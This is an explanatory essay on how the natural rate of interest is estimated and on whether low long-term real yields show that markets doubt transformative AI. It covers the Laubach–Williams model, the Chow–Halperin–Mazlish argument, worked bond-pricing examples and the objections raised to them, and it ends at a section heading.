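# Do low real interest rates show that markets do not expect transformative AI?

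## The natural rate of interest and how it is estimated

The natural rate of interest, written r* and read "r-star", is the real short-term interest rate that economists expect when an economy is at full strength and inflation is stable. "Real" means after subtracting expected inflation. A one-year loan at 5% has a real rate of about 2% if people expect prices to rise by 3% that year. Central banks use r* as a benchmark because a real policy rate above it tends to slow spending and lower inflation, while a rate below it tends to raise both. Estimates of r* for rich countries fell for decades, and economists still disagree about why and about how much of the fall has reversed.

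The fall matters for a debate about AI because in 2023 Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and J. Zachary Mazlish argued that low long-term real rates show that markets do not expect transformative AI soon. Transformative AI here means AI with an effect on the scale of the industrial revolution. Their evidence is the long-term real yield, the yearly real return promised by a bond held for ten to thirty years. Common measures of that yield and r* were more than two percentage points apart at the end of 2025, although people often treat the two as the same.

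The Swedish economist Knut Wicksell coined the term "natural rate of interest" in 1898, as Hartley recounts in *Survey Measures of the Natural Rate of Interest and Long-Run Policy Rate* (2026). Unlike a policy rate, the natural rate, or r*, cannot be observed directly, because it is the rate that would hold in a state the economy may not be in. Kevin Kliesen's *Comparing the FOMC's Estimate of R-Star with Alternative Estimates* (St. Louis Fed, 2026) quotes Milton Friedman's 1967 warning that a central bank cannot know the natural rate and that the rate itself moves. It also quotes the Harvard professor John H. Williams, who wrote in 1931 that the natural rate, "like faith, it is seen by its works." If prices stay stable, the bank's rate must have been close to the natural one. The statistical models used to estimate r* rest on the same reasoning.

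### The Laubach–Williams model

The best-known estimates come from a model by Federal Reserve economists Thomas Laubach and John C. Williams. In the standard growth model, the real rate follows the Ramsey rule, r = ρ + g/σ, where ρ is impatience, g is the growth of consumption and σ is people's willingness to shift consumption between years. Faster growth means a higher real rate because people who expect to be richer later have less reason to save now. So r* should move with the economy's trend growth, and *Measuring the Natural Rate of Interest* (Laubach and Williams 2001), the working-paper version of their 2003 article, estimates the two together.

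The equations below are in the slightly simpler form of Holston, Laubach and Williams (2023), in *Measuring the Natural Rate of Interest after COVID-19*. Each t is a quarter and each ε is a random shock. The output gap, ỹ, is the percentage by which GDP exceeds potential output, the level consistent with stable inflation. It depends on its own recent past and on how far the real short-term rate r has been from r*:

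ỹₜ = a₁ỹₜ₋₁ + a₂ỹₜ₋₂ + (aᵣ/2)[(rₜ₋₁ − r∗ₜ₋₁) + (rₜ₋₂ − r∗ₜ₋₂)] + ε

Inflation, π, depends on past inflation and on last quarter's output gap, with π̄ standing for average inflation two to four quarters back:

πₜ = b₁πₜ₋₁ + (1 − b₁)π̄ + b₂ỹₜ₋₁ + ε

The natural rate is trend growth g (here the annual growth rate of potential output) times a coefficient c, plus a residual z:

r∗ₜ = c·gₜ + zₜ

The term z covers everything else that could move r*, such as thrift, demographics or government borrowing. Both g and z follow random walks, so each quarter's value is last quarter's plus a shock. Potential output grows by g each quarter, plus a separate shock.

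Potential output, g and z are all hidden. To infer them the model uses a Kalman filter, a procedure that repeats the same few steps every quarter. It takes the current estimates of the hidden series, forecasts GDP and inflation from them, compares the forecasts with the data, and then revises:

new estimate = old estimate + K × (data − forecast)

The Kalman gain, K, is the weight the filter gives to a surprise. Suppose the estimate of r* is 2% and the Fed holds the real rate at 2%. The equations then imply that the rate neither stimulates nor restrains output. If output and inflation keep coming in weak, quarter after quarter, a 2% rate must have been restrictive, and the filter lowers its estimate of r*. The filter treats a single weak quarter mostly as noise.

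The relationships used to infer r* are weak. For the United States, Holston and colleagues estimate aᵣ, the effect of the real rate gap on the output gap, at −0.079 and b₂, the effect of the output gap on inflation, at 0.073. A real rate one percentage point above r* for two quarters therefore lowers the output gap by less than a tenth of a percentage point in the next quarter, which has almost no effect on inflation.

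It is also hard to estimate how much g and z vary from quarter to quarter. When Laubach and Williams estimated those variances by maximum likelihood, the usual method, both came out at zero, a known bias when the true movements are small. To avoid this bias, they first tested a preliminary series of potential output for a break in its growth rate and converted the test result into a ratio, λg, that fixes how variable trend growth is. They then let growth vary, held z constant, tested the output-gap equation for a shift, and converted that result into a similar ratio, λz, for z. Finally, they imposed both ratios and estimated the rest of the model.

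In 2017 Kathryn Holston joined Laubach and Williams to extend the model from the United States to Canada, the euro area and the United Kingdom, with c, the coefficient on trend growth, set to one. The pandemic violated the model's assumptions, as GDP collapsed in one quarter and rebounded in the next, with swings far larger than any in the previous half century. The New York Fed suspended publication of the estimates until May 2023. The 2023 version allows for larger shocks to output and inflation in the pandemic years, about nine times their normal size in the United States for the last three quarters of 2020. This reduces the Kalman gain, so data from those quarters hardly affect the estimate of r*. The new version also lets potential output fall temporarily in line with an Oxford index of lockdown strictness, and it estimates c again instead of fixing it at one. It drops the United Kingdom,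 where the link between interest rates and output had become too weak to give reliable results.

### The estimates and their error bands

The 2023 version gives these annual averages, in percent:

| | 1990 | 2007 | 2019 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| r*, United States | 3.6 | 2.5 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| r*, Canada | 3.5 | 2.7 | 1.7 | 1.5 |
| r*, euro area | 2.6 | 2.3 | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| Trend growth, United States | 3.3 | 2.8 | 2.1 | 1.8 |

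Most of the fall in the American natural rate, r*, came after 2007. Laubach and Williams (2016) found that r* was near zero after the Great Recession and showed no sign of rising again, even after the economy had nearly recovered. The New York Fed publishes quarterly updates in *Measuring the Natural Rate of Interest*. In February 2026, *The Post-Pandemic Global R∗*, a post by Marco Del Negro and colleagues on the bank's Liberty Street Economics blog, put American r* at about 1% in both the original model and the Holston version.

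The estimates have wide error bands. Holston and colleagues report a standard error of almost 1.6 percentage points for the last American observation, so a 95% band around the 2022 estimate runs from roughly −2% to +4%. Fiorentini, Galesi and colleagues (2026), in *Unobservable no more*, attribute most of this uncertainty to the weak links described above. If output did not respond to interest rates at all, output data would carry no information about z, however long the sample. The actual links are weak enough to come close to that case, so more years of data would not solve the problem. Assuming that the real rate always returns to r* narrows the bands considerably and changes the central path little.

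Changes in r* are easier to detect than its level. Del Negro and colleagues instead estimate r* by extracting the common trend from interest rates and inflation in eighteen countries. Their 95% interval for American r* in 2024 runs from about −1.5% to above 2%. Yet they find that it fell by about 3.3 percentage points between 1990 and 2019, with an interval of 1.4 to 5.1, well above zero.

Hindsight also complicates estimates of r*. Sophia Cho and John Williams, in Liberty Street Economics, distinguish real-time estimates, which use only the data available at the time, from retrospective ones, which use everything known today. A chart of r* in 1995 drawn in 2025 is retrospective, so it uses data that nobody had in 1995. In the 2001 paper, the typical error of an estimate made without later data was about 0.9 percentage points, slightly more than the 0.8 points by which r* itself typically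 varied. In the real-time series that Cho and Williams rebuilt from old data, the Holston estimate rose by a net quarter point from 2019 to 2024, to about 0.75%, according to MNI's *R-Star Likely Rose Post-Pandemic*, and the original model's estimate rose by half a point.

These differences can affect whether policymakers see a given interest rate as tight or loose. In August 2026, the federal funds rate was 3.50% to 3.75%. Fed policymakers' long-run estimates put that about half a point above neutral, but a medium-run estimate by Vasco Curdia of the San Francisco Fed suggested that policy was still stimulating the economy (Kitco, *One neutral rate estimate suggests Fed's policy stance is accommodative, paper says*, 2026).

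Buncic (2021), in *Econometric issues with Laubach and Williams' estimates of the natural rate*, argues that the steep downward trend in z in the 2017 version is an artefact of how λz was estimated. The model used for that step differs from the final model because it contains an extra constant and omits a restriction that ties the effect of growth to the effect of the interest rate. These differences inflate the break test. When Buncic ran the procedure on artificial data in which z never moved, it still produced estimates of movement, and in as many as 45.7% of the runs these were larger than the estimate from the real data. After Buncic corrected the mismatch, λz was close to zero and statistically insignificant.

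Buncic also found that starting the US sample in 1967 or 1972 instead of 1961 makes the latest r* estimates negative. Because the policy rate is one of the inputs, a central bank that holds rates high for long enough will raise the estimate of r*, the benchmark it uses to judge its own policy.

The 2023 revision made the assumptions of the three steps consistent with each other, and its American λz is smaller than the one from pre-pandemic data. In its estimates, American r* fell by 2.8 percentage points between 1990 and 2022. Trend growth fell by 1.5 points, which at the estimated c of 1.13 accounts for about 1.7 points of the fall in r*, leaving 1.1 for z. More than half the fall therefore remains even without z. However, Buncic also disputes part of the growth slowdown, arguing that the 2008–09 crash lowered the filter's estimate of trend growth for years afterwards.

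### Why r* fell

In 2013 Lawrence Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, revived the old phrase "secular stagnation" for his diagnosis that saving persistently exceeds investment demand, which holds r* very low. A central bank cannot cut its policy rate far below zero, so if r* is low enough, even a rate of zero is too high and the economy keeps falling short of full employment. Summers suggested several causes, including slower population growth, cheaper machinery (so that a given investment project absorbs less saving) and a shift of income towards people who save more of it.

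Ben Bernanke, then a Federal Reserve governor, had offered a different account in 2005. He pointed to a global saving glut, in which emerging economies, many of them hurt by the financial crises of the 1990s, were sending their savings abroad and bidding up the price of safe assets. Low rates caused by a glut could end sooner than those caused by an ageing population at home, because foreign governments can change the policies behind the glut.

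*What Next for r∗?* (Rachel, 2025) combines these forces and others in one model of the advanced economies. Households supply capital by saving, firms and governments demand it, and r* is the rate at which supply equals demand. In the model, r* falls from about 5% around 1970 to about 0.6% in 2025 (with a range of 0% to 1.2%), then drifts down towards zero by 2050.

Slower growth and demographics caused much of the fall in the natural rate, r*. Longer retirements made people save more, while slower population growth lowered the demand for capital and changed its supply. A rising risk premium, the extra return investors require on risky assets, lowered the safe rate almost one for one. Higher government debt and more generous public pensions kept r* from falling further. Higher markups, the margin of prices over costs, first lowered r* but have raised it by about half a percentage point since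 about 2020. Rachel leaves out rising inequality, which lowered r* by about one percentage point over thirty years, according to other studies.

The individual contributions do not add up to the total because the forces interact. The total also depends heavily on what people in the model can foresee. The estimate of r* for 2025 rises from 0.6% to 1.2% if they foresee every shock decades ahead, or to 1.5% if the economy adjusts instantly to each new shock.

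Del Negro and colleagues emphasize investors' demand for safety. Investors accept a lower return on government bonds because those bonds are safe and easy to sell, and economists call the return they give up the convenience yield. They estimate that a rise in this yield explains 0.85 percentage points of a 3.1-point fall in American r* between 1990 and 2019. This suggests that a substantial part of the decline did not come from changes in expected growth. Rachel also models an AI-driven growth boom, which raises r* by about one point over several years. Returning to pre-2008 levels would take several such changes at once.

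### Model-based r*, market-based r* and the long-term yield

The models described so far infer r* from the economy's past behaviour, but it can also be estimated from bond prices. Treasury Inflation-Protected Securities (TIPS) are US government bonds whose payments rise with consumer prices, so their yields are real. The yields on bonds of different lengths imply a forward rate, which is the rate for a future period built into today's prices. If a ten-year TIPS yields 2% a year and a twenty-year one yields 2.5%, the implied rate for years 11 to 20 is about 3% a year, because 1.025²⁰ divided by 1.02¹⁰ is roughly 1.03¹⁰.

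A forward rate includes premiums as well as the short-term rate investors expect, so a forward rate of 3% does not mean that they expect short-term rates of 3%. Investors who lock money away for twenty years run risks that those who roll over short-term bonds do not, and they usually demand an extra return, called the term premium. TIPS yields also include a liquidity premium, because TIPS are harder to sell quickly than ordinary Treasury bonds. To estimate a market-based r*, economists fit a term-structure model, which splits yields into expected short-term rates and premiums, and keep only the expected rates. The label "market-based r*" is used loosely, though, and some economists treat the raw TIPS forward rate as a proxy for r*.

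Cho and Williams set the measures side by side in Liberty Street Economics' *Are Financial Markets Good Predictors of R-Star?* (2025). In percent:

| | Third quarter of 2018 | First quarter of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Holston model | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Median of five macroeconomic models | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| Median of six term-structure models | 0.6 | 1.3 |
| TIPS forward rate, five years starting in five years | 0.9 | 2.4 |

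In 2018 the different measures gave similar values. By 2025 the raw forward rate was more than a percentage point above the market-based r* and even further above the model-based one. In the St. Louis Fed comparison, the Holston estimate was a little under 1% at the end of 2025, while the ten-year TIPS rate ten years forward was a little over 3%. The six term-structure models strip out the premiums, but their estimates of r* for early 2025 still ranged from 0.4% to 1.7%.

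Surveys avoid the premiums because respondents state the rate they expect. Hartley collects banks' and investors' answers to central-bank questionnaires and finds that their expectations of the long-run policy rate rose after the pandemic. In the United States, these expectations have never differed from the Fed's own published median by more than 0.42 percentage points, so it is unclear whether respondents are making an independent judgement or repeating the Fed's.

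The model-based estimates are close to useless for the question about AI, because the filter revises r* only when GDP or inflation departs from its forecast. If every bond trader became convinced tomorrow that AI would double the world's growth rate in 2045, none of the model's inputs would change that day. Because the model treats trend growth as a random walk, its forecast of growth in 2045 is its current estimate, which was 1.8% for the United States in 2022. The new belief could affect r* only indirectly. If people who expected to be richer began to spend more now, output would run above forecast at a given interest rate, and the filter would slowly raise z. In the 2001 paper, the filter removed about a tenth of its existing error each quarter. A Holston estimate of 1% is therefore no evidence that anyone doubts transformative AI. Only yields or surveys could reflect such a belief from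 the day people form it.

Cho and Williams report that yields forecast poorly, which would make that advantage worth little. They tested how well each measure predicted the real federal funds rate three years ahead. The TIPS forward rate had essentially no predictive power. The real-time Holston estimate had some. When it was one percentage point higher, the real funds rate three years later was 0.76 points higher on average. A term-structure model known as DKW did nearly as well alone but added nothing when combined with the Holston estimate, and the Blue Chip survey of forecasters did worse. Williams drew the practical conclusion in November 2025, when he said he would "discount" the bond market's higher r*, according to Bloomberg's *Williams Says He'd Discount Bond Market's Neutral-Rate Estimate* (2025).

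There are also reasons to give this test less weight. Williams helped build the model that performed best, and that model explained only 16% of the variation in later real rates and typically missed by 1.9 points. The Fed also sets the rate the model predicted, and Fed officials follow estimates of this kind. Most importantly, the test looked three years ahead, with checks at four and five. The TIPS forward series it used begins in 1999, so no reading from that series could be checked against rates twenty years later until 2019.

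## The argument from low real rates to no transformative AI soon

Chow, Halperin and Mazlish first made their argument in *AGI and the EMH*, posted on 10 January 2023 on the Effective Altruism Forum, a website about how to do the most good. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, AI that can do any task at least as well as a person. EMH stands for the efficient market hypothesis, the idea that an asset's price already reflects all public information about it.

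That November they turned the post into a draft paper, *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (2023), which added new data and left out the post's trading advice. It also set a numerical threshold for transformative AI. Aligned AI, meaning AI whose goals match human values, counts as transformative if it raises world economic growth above 30% a year. They take the outcome of unaligned AI to be human extinction. A December 2024 version had a narrower title, *Transformative AI, existential risk, and real interest rates*.

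The newest version of the argument dates from June 2026. Andrews and Farboodi, in a July 2026 revision of *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025), summarise it as the same argument with the same proviso that if AI makes people less certain about their future consumption, they may save more as a precaution, which would lower rates. Christensen and Rudebusch (2026) also cite the argument in their work on r*.

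The argument has four premises:

1. If investors expected AI to cause explosive growth, long-term real interest rates would be high.
2. If investors expected AI to cause human extinction, long-term real interest rates would also be high.
3. Market prices reflect the best available forecast.
4. Long-term real interest rates are low.

The 2023 post concludes that either transformative AI is unlikely in the next 30 to 50 years, or the bond market is badly wrong and anyone who sees the mistake can profit from it. The post leans towards trusting the market, though it describes its argument as only one of several models a forecaster should consider.

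The evidence that real rates were low was easy to check. The American 30-year real yield was below zero in March 2022 and 1.6% at the end of that year. In autumn 2021 the British government sold a 50-year inflation-linked bond at a real yield of −2.4%, so buyers who held it to maturity were guaranteed to lose purchasing power.

### The Ramsey rule

The first two premises come from the Ramsey rule, which also ties r* to trend growth in the Laubach–Williams model. Suppose a household consumes C₀ this year and expects to consume C₁ next year. It can give up one unit of consumption now, lend it at the real rate r, and receive e^r units in a year. An extra unit matters less to people who already have a lot, and economists usually write its value as C^(−1/σ). With σ = 1, doubling someone's consumption halves the value of an extra unit. The household also discounts next year by e^(−ρ), because it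 is impatient and may not be alive. It goes on lending until the unit it gives up is worth exactly as much as what it gets back:

C₀^(−1/σ) = e^(−ρ) × e^r × C₁^(−1/σ)

If consumption grows at the rate g, then C₁ = C₀ × e^g. Substituting this and taking logarithms gives the rule:

r = ρ + g/σ

(The 2023 post has r = ρ + σg, because σ there stands for the inverse of the σ used here.)

People who expect to be much richer want to borrow against their future income. They can't all borrow, because someone has to lend, so the interest rate rises until enough of them are willing to lend. In the 2023 draft, Chow and colleagues set σ = 1 and ρ = 1%. Growth of 1% a year then implies a real rate of 2%, close to what rich countries have seen, while growth of 30% implies a real rate of 31%. No real rate in their 2023 data exceeded 5%.

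Extinction risk raises the real rate through ρ, which includes the chance of dying. Each percentage point of yearly extinction risk adds about one point to the rate. The post gives the example of someone who expects a 50% chance that humanity dies out next year and an unchanged income otherwise. If this person borrows $10 at a real rate of zero, the expected repayment is $5, because there is a 50% chance that nobody will be left to repay. Borrowing stays attractive until the real rate reaches 100%.

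### What low yields rule out

The rule in this form assumes that people know the future. To allow for uncertainty, Chow and colleagues took a forecast by the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra, which gives transformative AI a 2% chance each year until 2030, 3% through 2036 and 4% through 2052. Those chances compound to about 63% over the thirty years. The authors assumed that such an AI would be unaligned with a probability of 15%, and that growth would otherwise stay at 1.8%. They then varied the timeline:

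| Chance of transformative AI | Rise in the 30-year real rate (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| 10% by 2043 | 0.5 |
| 20% by 2043 | 1.1 |
| 45% by 2043 (roughly Cotra's forecast) | 3 |
| 50% by 2032 | 6.5 |
| 50% by 2027 | 13.0 |

They concluded that investors were decisively rejecting transformative AI within ten years, and probably also a timeline like Cotra's. The case against the shortest timelines is much stronger than the case against a 10% or 20% chance of transformative AI by 2043, and a simpler calculation shows why.

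The calculation is not the authors' own, but it uses the calibration from their 2023 draft. Suppose everyone expects growth of 1% for twenty years. In year 20 growth jumps to 30% with probability p, and otherwise it stays at 1%. Consider a bond that pays one unit of consumption in year 30. Without the boom, that payment is worth e^(−0.02 × 30), or 0.549 units today. With the boom, the discount rate is 2% for twenty years and 31% for ten, so the payment is worth e^(−3.5), or 0.030 units. People would by then be about eighteen times richer than they would have been without the boom, and one more unit would hardly matter to them. The price today is the average of the two values, and the yield follows from the price:

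P = (1 − p) × 0.549 + p × 0.030

yield = −ln(P) / 30

In percent a year, with continuous compounding:

| Probability of the boom | 0% | 10% | 20% | 50% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30-year yield | 2.0 | 2.3 | 2.7 | 4.1 | 11.7 |
| Forward rate, years 20 to 30 | 2.0 | 3.0 | 4.1 | 8.4 | 31.0 |

With a 20% chance of a boom, the forward rate is only 4.1%, well below 7.8%, the probability-weighted average of 2% and 31%. This is because investors average the bond's value over the possible outcomes, not the interest rate. A boom can at most make the bond's payment worthless, so a 20% chance of one can lower the price by at most 20%, however large the boom. For a thirty-year bond, that raises the yield by at most about 0.7 percentage points.

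Extinction does make the payment worthless. If it happens within thirty years with probability p, it adds −ln(1 − p)/30 to the yield, which is again about 0.7 points at 20%. We can therefore infer almost nothing from the yield about which of the two outcomes investors have in mind. Likewise, in the paper's model with Cotra's timeline, raising the chance that AI is unaligned from 0% to 100% moves the 30-year rate only from 5.8% to 6.3%.

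A low 30-year yield is thus strong evidence against investors being nearly certain of transformative AI, but weak evidence that they give it less than a 20% chance. Raising the probability from 0% to 20% adds 0.7 percentage points to the yield, while raising it from 50% to 100% adds more than seven. Shorter bonds make it easier to rule out earlier dates, because a 20% chance of extinction within ten years would add about 2.2 points to the ten-year yield.

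### The natural rate as a baseline

To find an extra 0.7 points in a yield, one has to know what the yield would be without AI. If investors expected only ordinary growth, a long-term real yield would roughly equal the average r* they expected over the life of the bond, plus the term premium and the liquidity premium. Any yield above that sum could reflect AI.

The Holston estimate of r* has the advantage that it hardly responds to beliefs about distant growth, so it does not already contain the expectation one is trying to detect. But its standard error is more than twice the 0.7 points that a 20% chance of a boom would add. The term-structure models also disagree with each other by more than 0.7 points, and their estimates may already reflect beliefs about AI.

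The model's baseline is also too high. It gives a real rate of 2.8% with no prospect of transformative AI, when the actual 30-year yield was 1.6%. The paper attributes this gap to the model's simplicity, since it leaves out precautionary saving, and relies on the difference in rates between scenarios instead of their level. That is reasonable when the difference is 6.5 or 13 points, but when it is 0.5 or 1.1 points, the baseline error is about as large as the effect or larger.

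Halperin has more recently described the test in modest terms. In *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), a Mercatus Center podcast recorded in March of that year, he called it "a simple gut check" on growth of 30%, or at least above 10%. He said growth of 5% would be astounding by recent standards but hard to detect in interest rates. The arithmetic is consistent with this: with σ = 1, a 20% chance that growth runs at 5% instead of 2% for the next thirty years would add only about 0.4 points to the 30-year yield. He drew his conclusion for the extreme scenario on a short horizon, and he considers a rapid acceleration quite possible in the long run.

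### Why interest rates and not share prices

*Against using stock prices to forecast AI timelines*, an appendix by Chow, Halperin and Mazlish to the 2023 post, gives four reasons not to rely on the share prices of chipmakers and AI developers. The most important is that the prospect of aligned AI and the prospect of extinction both raise interest rates but push share prices in opposite directions. Aligned AI may bring large profits, but shares are worth nothing if everyone is dead. An unremarkable share price could therefore mean that investors expect no transformative AI or that they consider both outcomes possible.

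Even if AI is aligned, its developers may not keep the profits. OpenAI had promised at the time to cap its investors' returns, and a government might nationalise a company with technology this powerful. The company that succeeds may also not be publicly traded.

The remaining reason is that a share price is the present value of future profits, and faster growth raises both the profits and the interest rate at which investors discount them. Whether share prices rise or fall on balance depends on σ, and economists disagree about its value. Andrews and Farboodi prefer bonds for a related reason. A safe bond's payment is fixed, so its price moves only when investors change how they value future money, while a share price can also move when expected profits change.

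A commenter on the appendix suggested comparing AI companies' shares with other shares. This would remove much of the discounting problem, since the same interest rates affect both, but it would not help with extinction, which would make all shares worthless. Another commenter pointed out that nobody knows what Nvidia would be worth without an AI boom. Nobody knows what bond yields would be without one either, as the uncertainty about r* shows.

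### Could anyone profit if the market were wrong?

Even if investors do not expect transformative AI, they could be mistaken, so the argument also assumes that market prices are the best forecast available. Chow and colleagues defend this assumption mainly by pointing to the money at stake. They estimate that if long-term rates should be three percentage points higher, investors in US government bonds are overpaying by at least $1 trillion. Traders compete to find errors far smaller than that, and their trades push prices towards the right level.

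The paper also gives examples of market prices that seem to have reflected information before it was public. After the space shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986, investors appear to have identified the company responsible before anyone had published a definitive finding. In 1954 the economist Armen Alchian correctly inferred from share prices that the new hydrogen bombs used lithium. Shares of lithium producers had risen by 461%, while those of companies producing radioactive metals were flat. These examples are only weakly relevant to AI. Some people already knew about the lithium, and some engineers had good reason to suspect the faulty part, so trading could bring their knowledge into prices. Nobody has that kind of knowledge about growth in the 2040s. The paper lists tests of how well markets forecast over long horizons as future work.

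Commenters on the post argued over a harder case, the start of the Covid pandemic. American shares began to fall steeply around 20 February 2020. Some commenters had been stocking up on supplies since the beginning of the month and thought investors had been slow. Others answered that the timing was reasonable, because the virus was not visibly spreading in several countries outside China until about 21 February. If investors were slow, it was only by weeks. But they had earlier pandemics to compare Covid with, and they have no precedent for explosive growth from AI.

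Any such evidence is also limited by a problem that the economist Eugene Fama pointed out in 1970. Testing whether a price is right requires a model of what the right price would be, so every test of market efficiency also tests the model. If transformative AI arrived in 2035 after years of low yields, economists could not tell from the yields alone whether investors had failed to foresee it or had foreseen it without rates responding as the Ramsey rule implies.

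Anyone who thinks the market is wrong can bet against long-term government bonds. A short seller borrows bonds, sells them, and buys them back later, making a profit if yields have risen, because bond prices fall when yields rise. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish estimate that a fund of inflation-linked bonds with an average duration of twenty years would lose about 60% of its value if yields rose by three percentage points. That estimate is a linear approximation. For a single payment due in twenty years, the exact loss is about 45%, still a large gain for a short seller. They note that Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, wrote publicly that he had made such a bet.

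The trade could take decades to pay off, and it might first lose so much that the investor has to close it. The authors acknowledge this risk. Professional traders are rarely that patient. According to one commenter, nobody at the trading firm Jane Street could use the firm's money for an interest-rate bet that might last several years, and a trader who wanted to make one would have to leave and raise hundreds of millions of dollars elsewhere.

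A more basic difficulty is that the winnings may arrive too late to be useful. Jakob (2023), in *No, the EMH does not imply that markets have long AGI timelines*, asks what someone would pay today for a machine that pays out $100 on the day after transformative AI arrives. Its owner will by then be either dead or so rich that $100 means nothing. Nobody would buy the machine the day before the payout, so nobody would buy it the day before that, and so on back to the present. A bet on rising rates pays off in time only if many other people come to expect transformative AI well before it arrives.

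Well-informed investors could still spend more and save less, but Jakob estimates that tens of millions of people would have to do so before interest rates moved. On this view, the long-term real yield reflects the expectations of upper-middle-class savers in America and Europe more than those of the best-informed traders.

The post anticipates part of this objection. It argues that the market would fail to correct itself in time only if AI took over almost overnight and investors remained oblivious until then. If growth climbed over several years, bond yields would rise while money still mattered, and people who had bet on the rise could spend their profits. The post's replies to commenters add that every bet against a market price depends on other people eventually agreeing, so the objection would apply to any mispriced asset. That reply is less convincing, because someone who buys an undervalued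 company can usually hold it and collect the profits even if nobody else ever agrees, while someone who bets on the end of the world cannot collect at all.

The paper's better answer is that people can borrow instead of short selling. Someone who takes out a long loan at today's rate and spends the money now benefits even if the market never corrects. A short seller usually has to leave the proceeds with a broker as collateral and so cannot spend them. But private borrowers pay higher rates than governments do. In the paper's model, someone who gives transformative AI a 20% chance by 2043 should think that 30-year rates are about 1.1 percentage points too low. If a bank charges that person two percentage points more than the government pays, the loan is no longer a bargain. Borrowing therefore mainly suits people who believe in very short timelines, and they can borrow only as much as lenders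 allow.

Investors who do expect transformative AI soon also have a better option than betting against bonds. Carl, a commenter under Jakob's post, reported that many such investors he knew were buying shares in AI companies for the higher returns, and that some liked cheap 30-year mortgages. Their views would affect share prices long before they affected bond yields. But Carl also reported that people without short timelines held most of the capital in the bond market, as Chow and colleagues had inferred from the yields.

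Another commenter doubted that bond traders had any opinion about transformative AI, since a price can only aggregate judgements that somebody has made. This objection was stronger in January 2023 than it is now. Andrews and Farboodi found that long-term Treasury yields moved significantly around the release of major AI models between November 2022 and December 2025, so at least some bond investors appear to be paying attention. However, the yields fell, whereas under the simplest form of the argument, good news about AI should raise them.

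## Would expecting transformative AI raise interest rates?

Whether the fall in yields around AI releases counts against the argument depends on how closely interest rates follow expected growth. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish looked for this link, which the Ramsey rule predicts, in bond markets. Their critics have suggested several reasons why AI might weaken or reverse it.

### Growth and interest rates in the data

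In their 2023 draft, Chow and colleagues plot the yields of inflation-linked bonds in the United States, the United Kingdom, Australia and Canada against economic growth over the following ten to twenty years. Higher yields preceded faster growth. On the best-fit line, an American ten-year real yield of 1.6%, its level at the end of 2022, corresponds to average growth of 2.6% over the next decade. They warn against taking such estimates seriously, and the sample is smaller than it looks because the American data begin in 1999 and by 2022 covered little more than two non-overlapping decades.

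Their main test uses forecasts instead of later growth. The survey firm Consensus Economics collects professional forecasts for 89 countries, including expected growth and inflation over the next ten years. Chow and colleagues compared changes in these forecasts with changes in ten-year real rates, after subtracting an estimate of default risk:

change in real rate = α + β × change in expected growth

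The coefficient β is the number of percentage points by which the real rate rose, on average, when expected growth rose by one point. In each cell below, the first estimate uses expected consumption growth and the second uses expected GDP growth:

| Time between surveys | Inflation-linked bonds | Ordinary bonds minus expected inflation |
|---|---|---|
| One survey to the next | 0.50, 0.99 | 0.23, 0.42 |
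| Two years | 0.44, 0.41 | 0.28, 0.33 |
| Five years | 0.63, 0.40 | 0.82, 0.89 |

The average is 0.53. The R² values run from 0.01 to 0.10, so expected growth explained between 1% and 10% of the variation in real rate changes. Other forces moved real rates far more than expected growth did, though a low R² does not make a coefficient wrong.

If the Ramsey rule held exactly, β would equal 1/σ, so a β of 0.53 would imply a σ of about 1.9, whereas the authors' calibration uses 1. A rise in expected growth from 1% to 30% would then add about 15 percentage points to the real rate instead of 29. With a β of 0.2, it would add about six, which would still be hard to miss. Errors in the survey data probably bias β downwards, so the true effect may be larger.

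But these figures extrapolate far beyond the regression's data. To limit noise, Chow and colleagues dropped every case in which expected growth changed by more than half a percentage point between consecutive surveys. (They report that the signs stay the same with those cases included.) A jump from 1% to 30% is 58 times as large as the biggest change they kept. Growth in the sample was of a familiar kind, in which wages rose along with output, so the regressions cannot show how savers would respond to growth that threatened their jobs. They also do not establish that growth expectations caused the changes in rates. Chow and colleagues plan a test based on patents that would come closer to establishing this, but that part of their draft was unfinished.

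Other economists have found a weaker link or none. *Some Evidence on Secular Drivers of US Safe Real Rates* (Lunsford and West, 2019) found no positive long-run correlation between productivity growth and American real rates. The paper examined more than thirty possible influences, mostly with annual data from 1890 to 2016, and the demographic ones behaved more as theory predicts. Real rates were higher when total hours worked grew faster and lower when more of the population was aged 40 to 64, the years in which people save most. Andrews and Farboodi list four more studies, published between 2013 and 2024, that found a modest or negative relationship between growth and real rates.

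Chow and colleagues reply that most of this research measures real rates badly. Before inflation-linked bonds existed, researchers had to estimate expected inflation, usually from past inflation. In September 2023, that method would have given an American forecast of 3.7% when professional forecasters expected 2.7%, an error of one percentage point in the real rate. Old government bonds also carried a risk of default. And over a few years, higher rates can go with lower growth, because a central bank slows growth when it raises rates.

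The point about central banks is a weaker objection to Lunsford and West, because they looked at long-run correlations. But their century of data is noisy, and the cleaner data cover only a few decades. Together, the studies suggest that ordinary changes in expected growth have a positive but modest effect on real rates. Other forces can easily hide this effect.

### Uncertain growth

Precautionary saving, the extra saving that people do because their future is uncertain, adds a third term to the Ramsey rule. If the logarithm of consumption growth follows a bell curve with mean g and variance Var, the rule becomes:

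r = ρ + g/σ − Var/(2σ²)

The variance lowers the rate because an extra unit of consumption matters most to people who turn out poor, so savers give the bad outcomes extra weight. In ordinary years, with σ = 1 and a standard deviation of two percentage points, it lowers the one-year rate by only 0.02 percentage points.

Uncertainty about AI is different because it concerns growth over decades. If growth will be constant for the next thirty years but its rate is unknown, any forecast error accumulates every year, and the same standard deviation of two points lowers the thirty-year yield by 0.6 points. A standard deviation of about 2.6 points would cancel the effect of an extra point of expected growth.

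In a 2026 model by Wachter and Wachter, expected long-term growth is about 7%, but with substantial risk. With σ = 1, the real rate would rise by five percentage points if growth were certain to rise from 2% to 7%. In their model, the safe rate rises by only about half a point, while the extra return that investors demand on shares rises by about three points. Investors could therefore be very optimistic about AI without bond yields rising much.

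But uncertainty alone cannot reverse the effect. Chow and colleagues show that if AI might raise people's consumption and could not lower it, the real rate must rise, as in the earlier worked example. The rate can fall only if savers think AI could leave them poorer than they would be without it.

### Gains that go to a few

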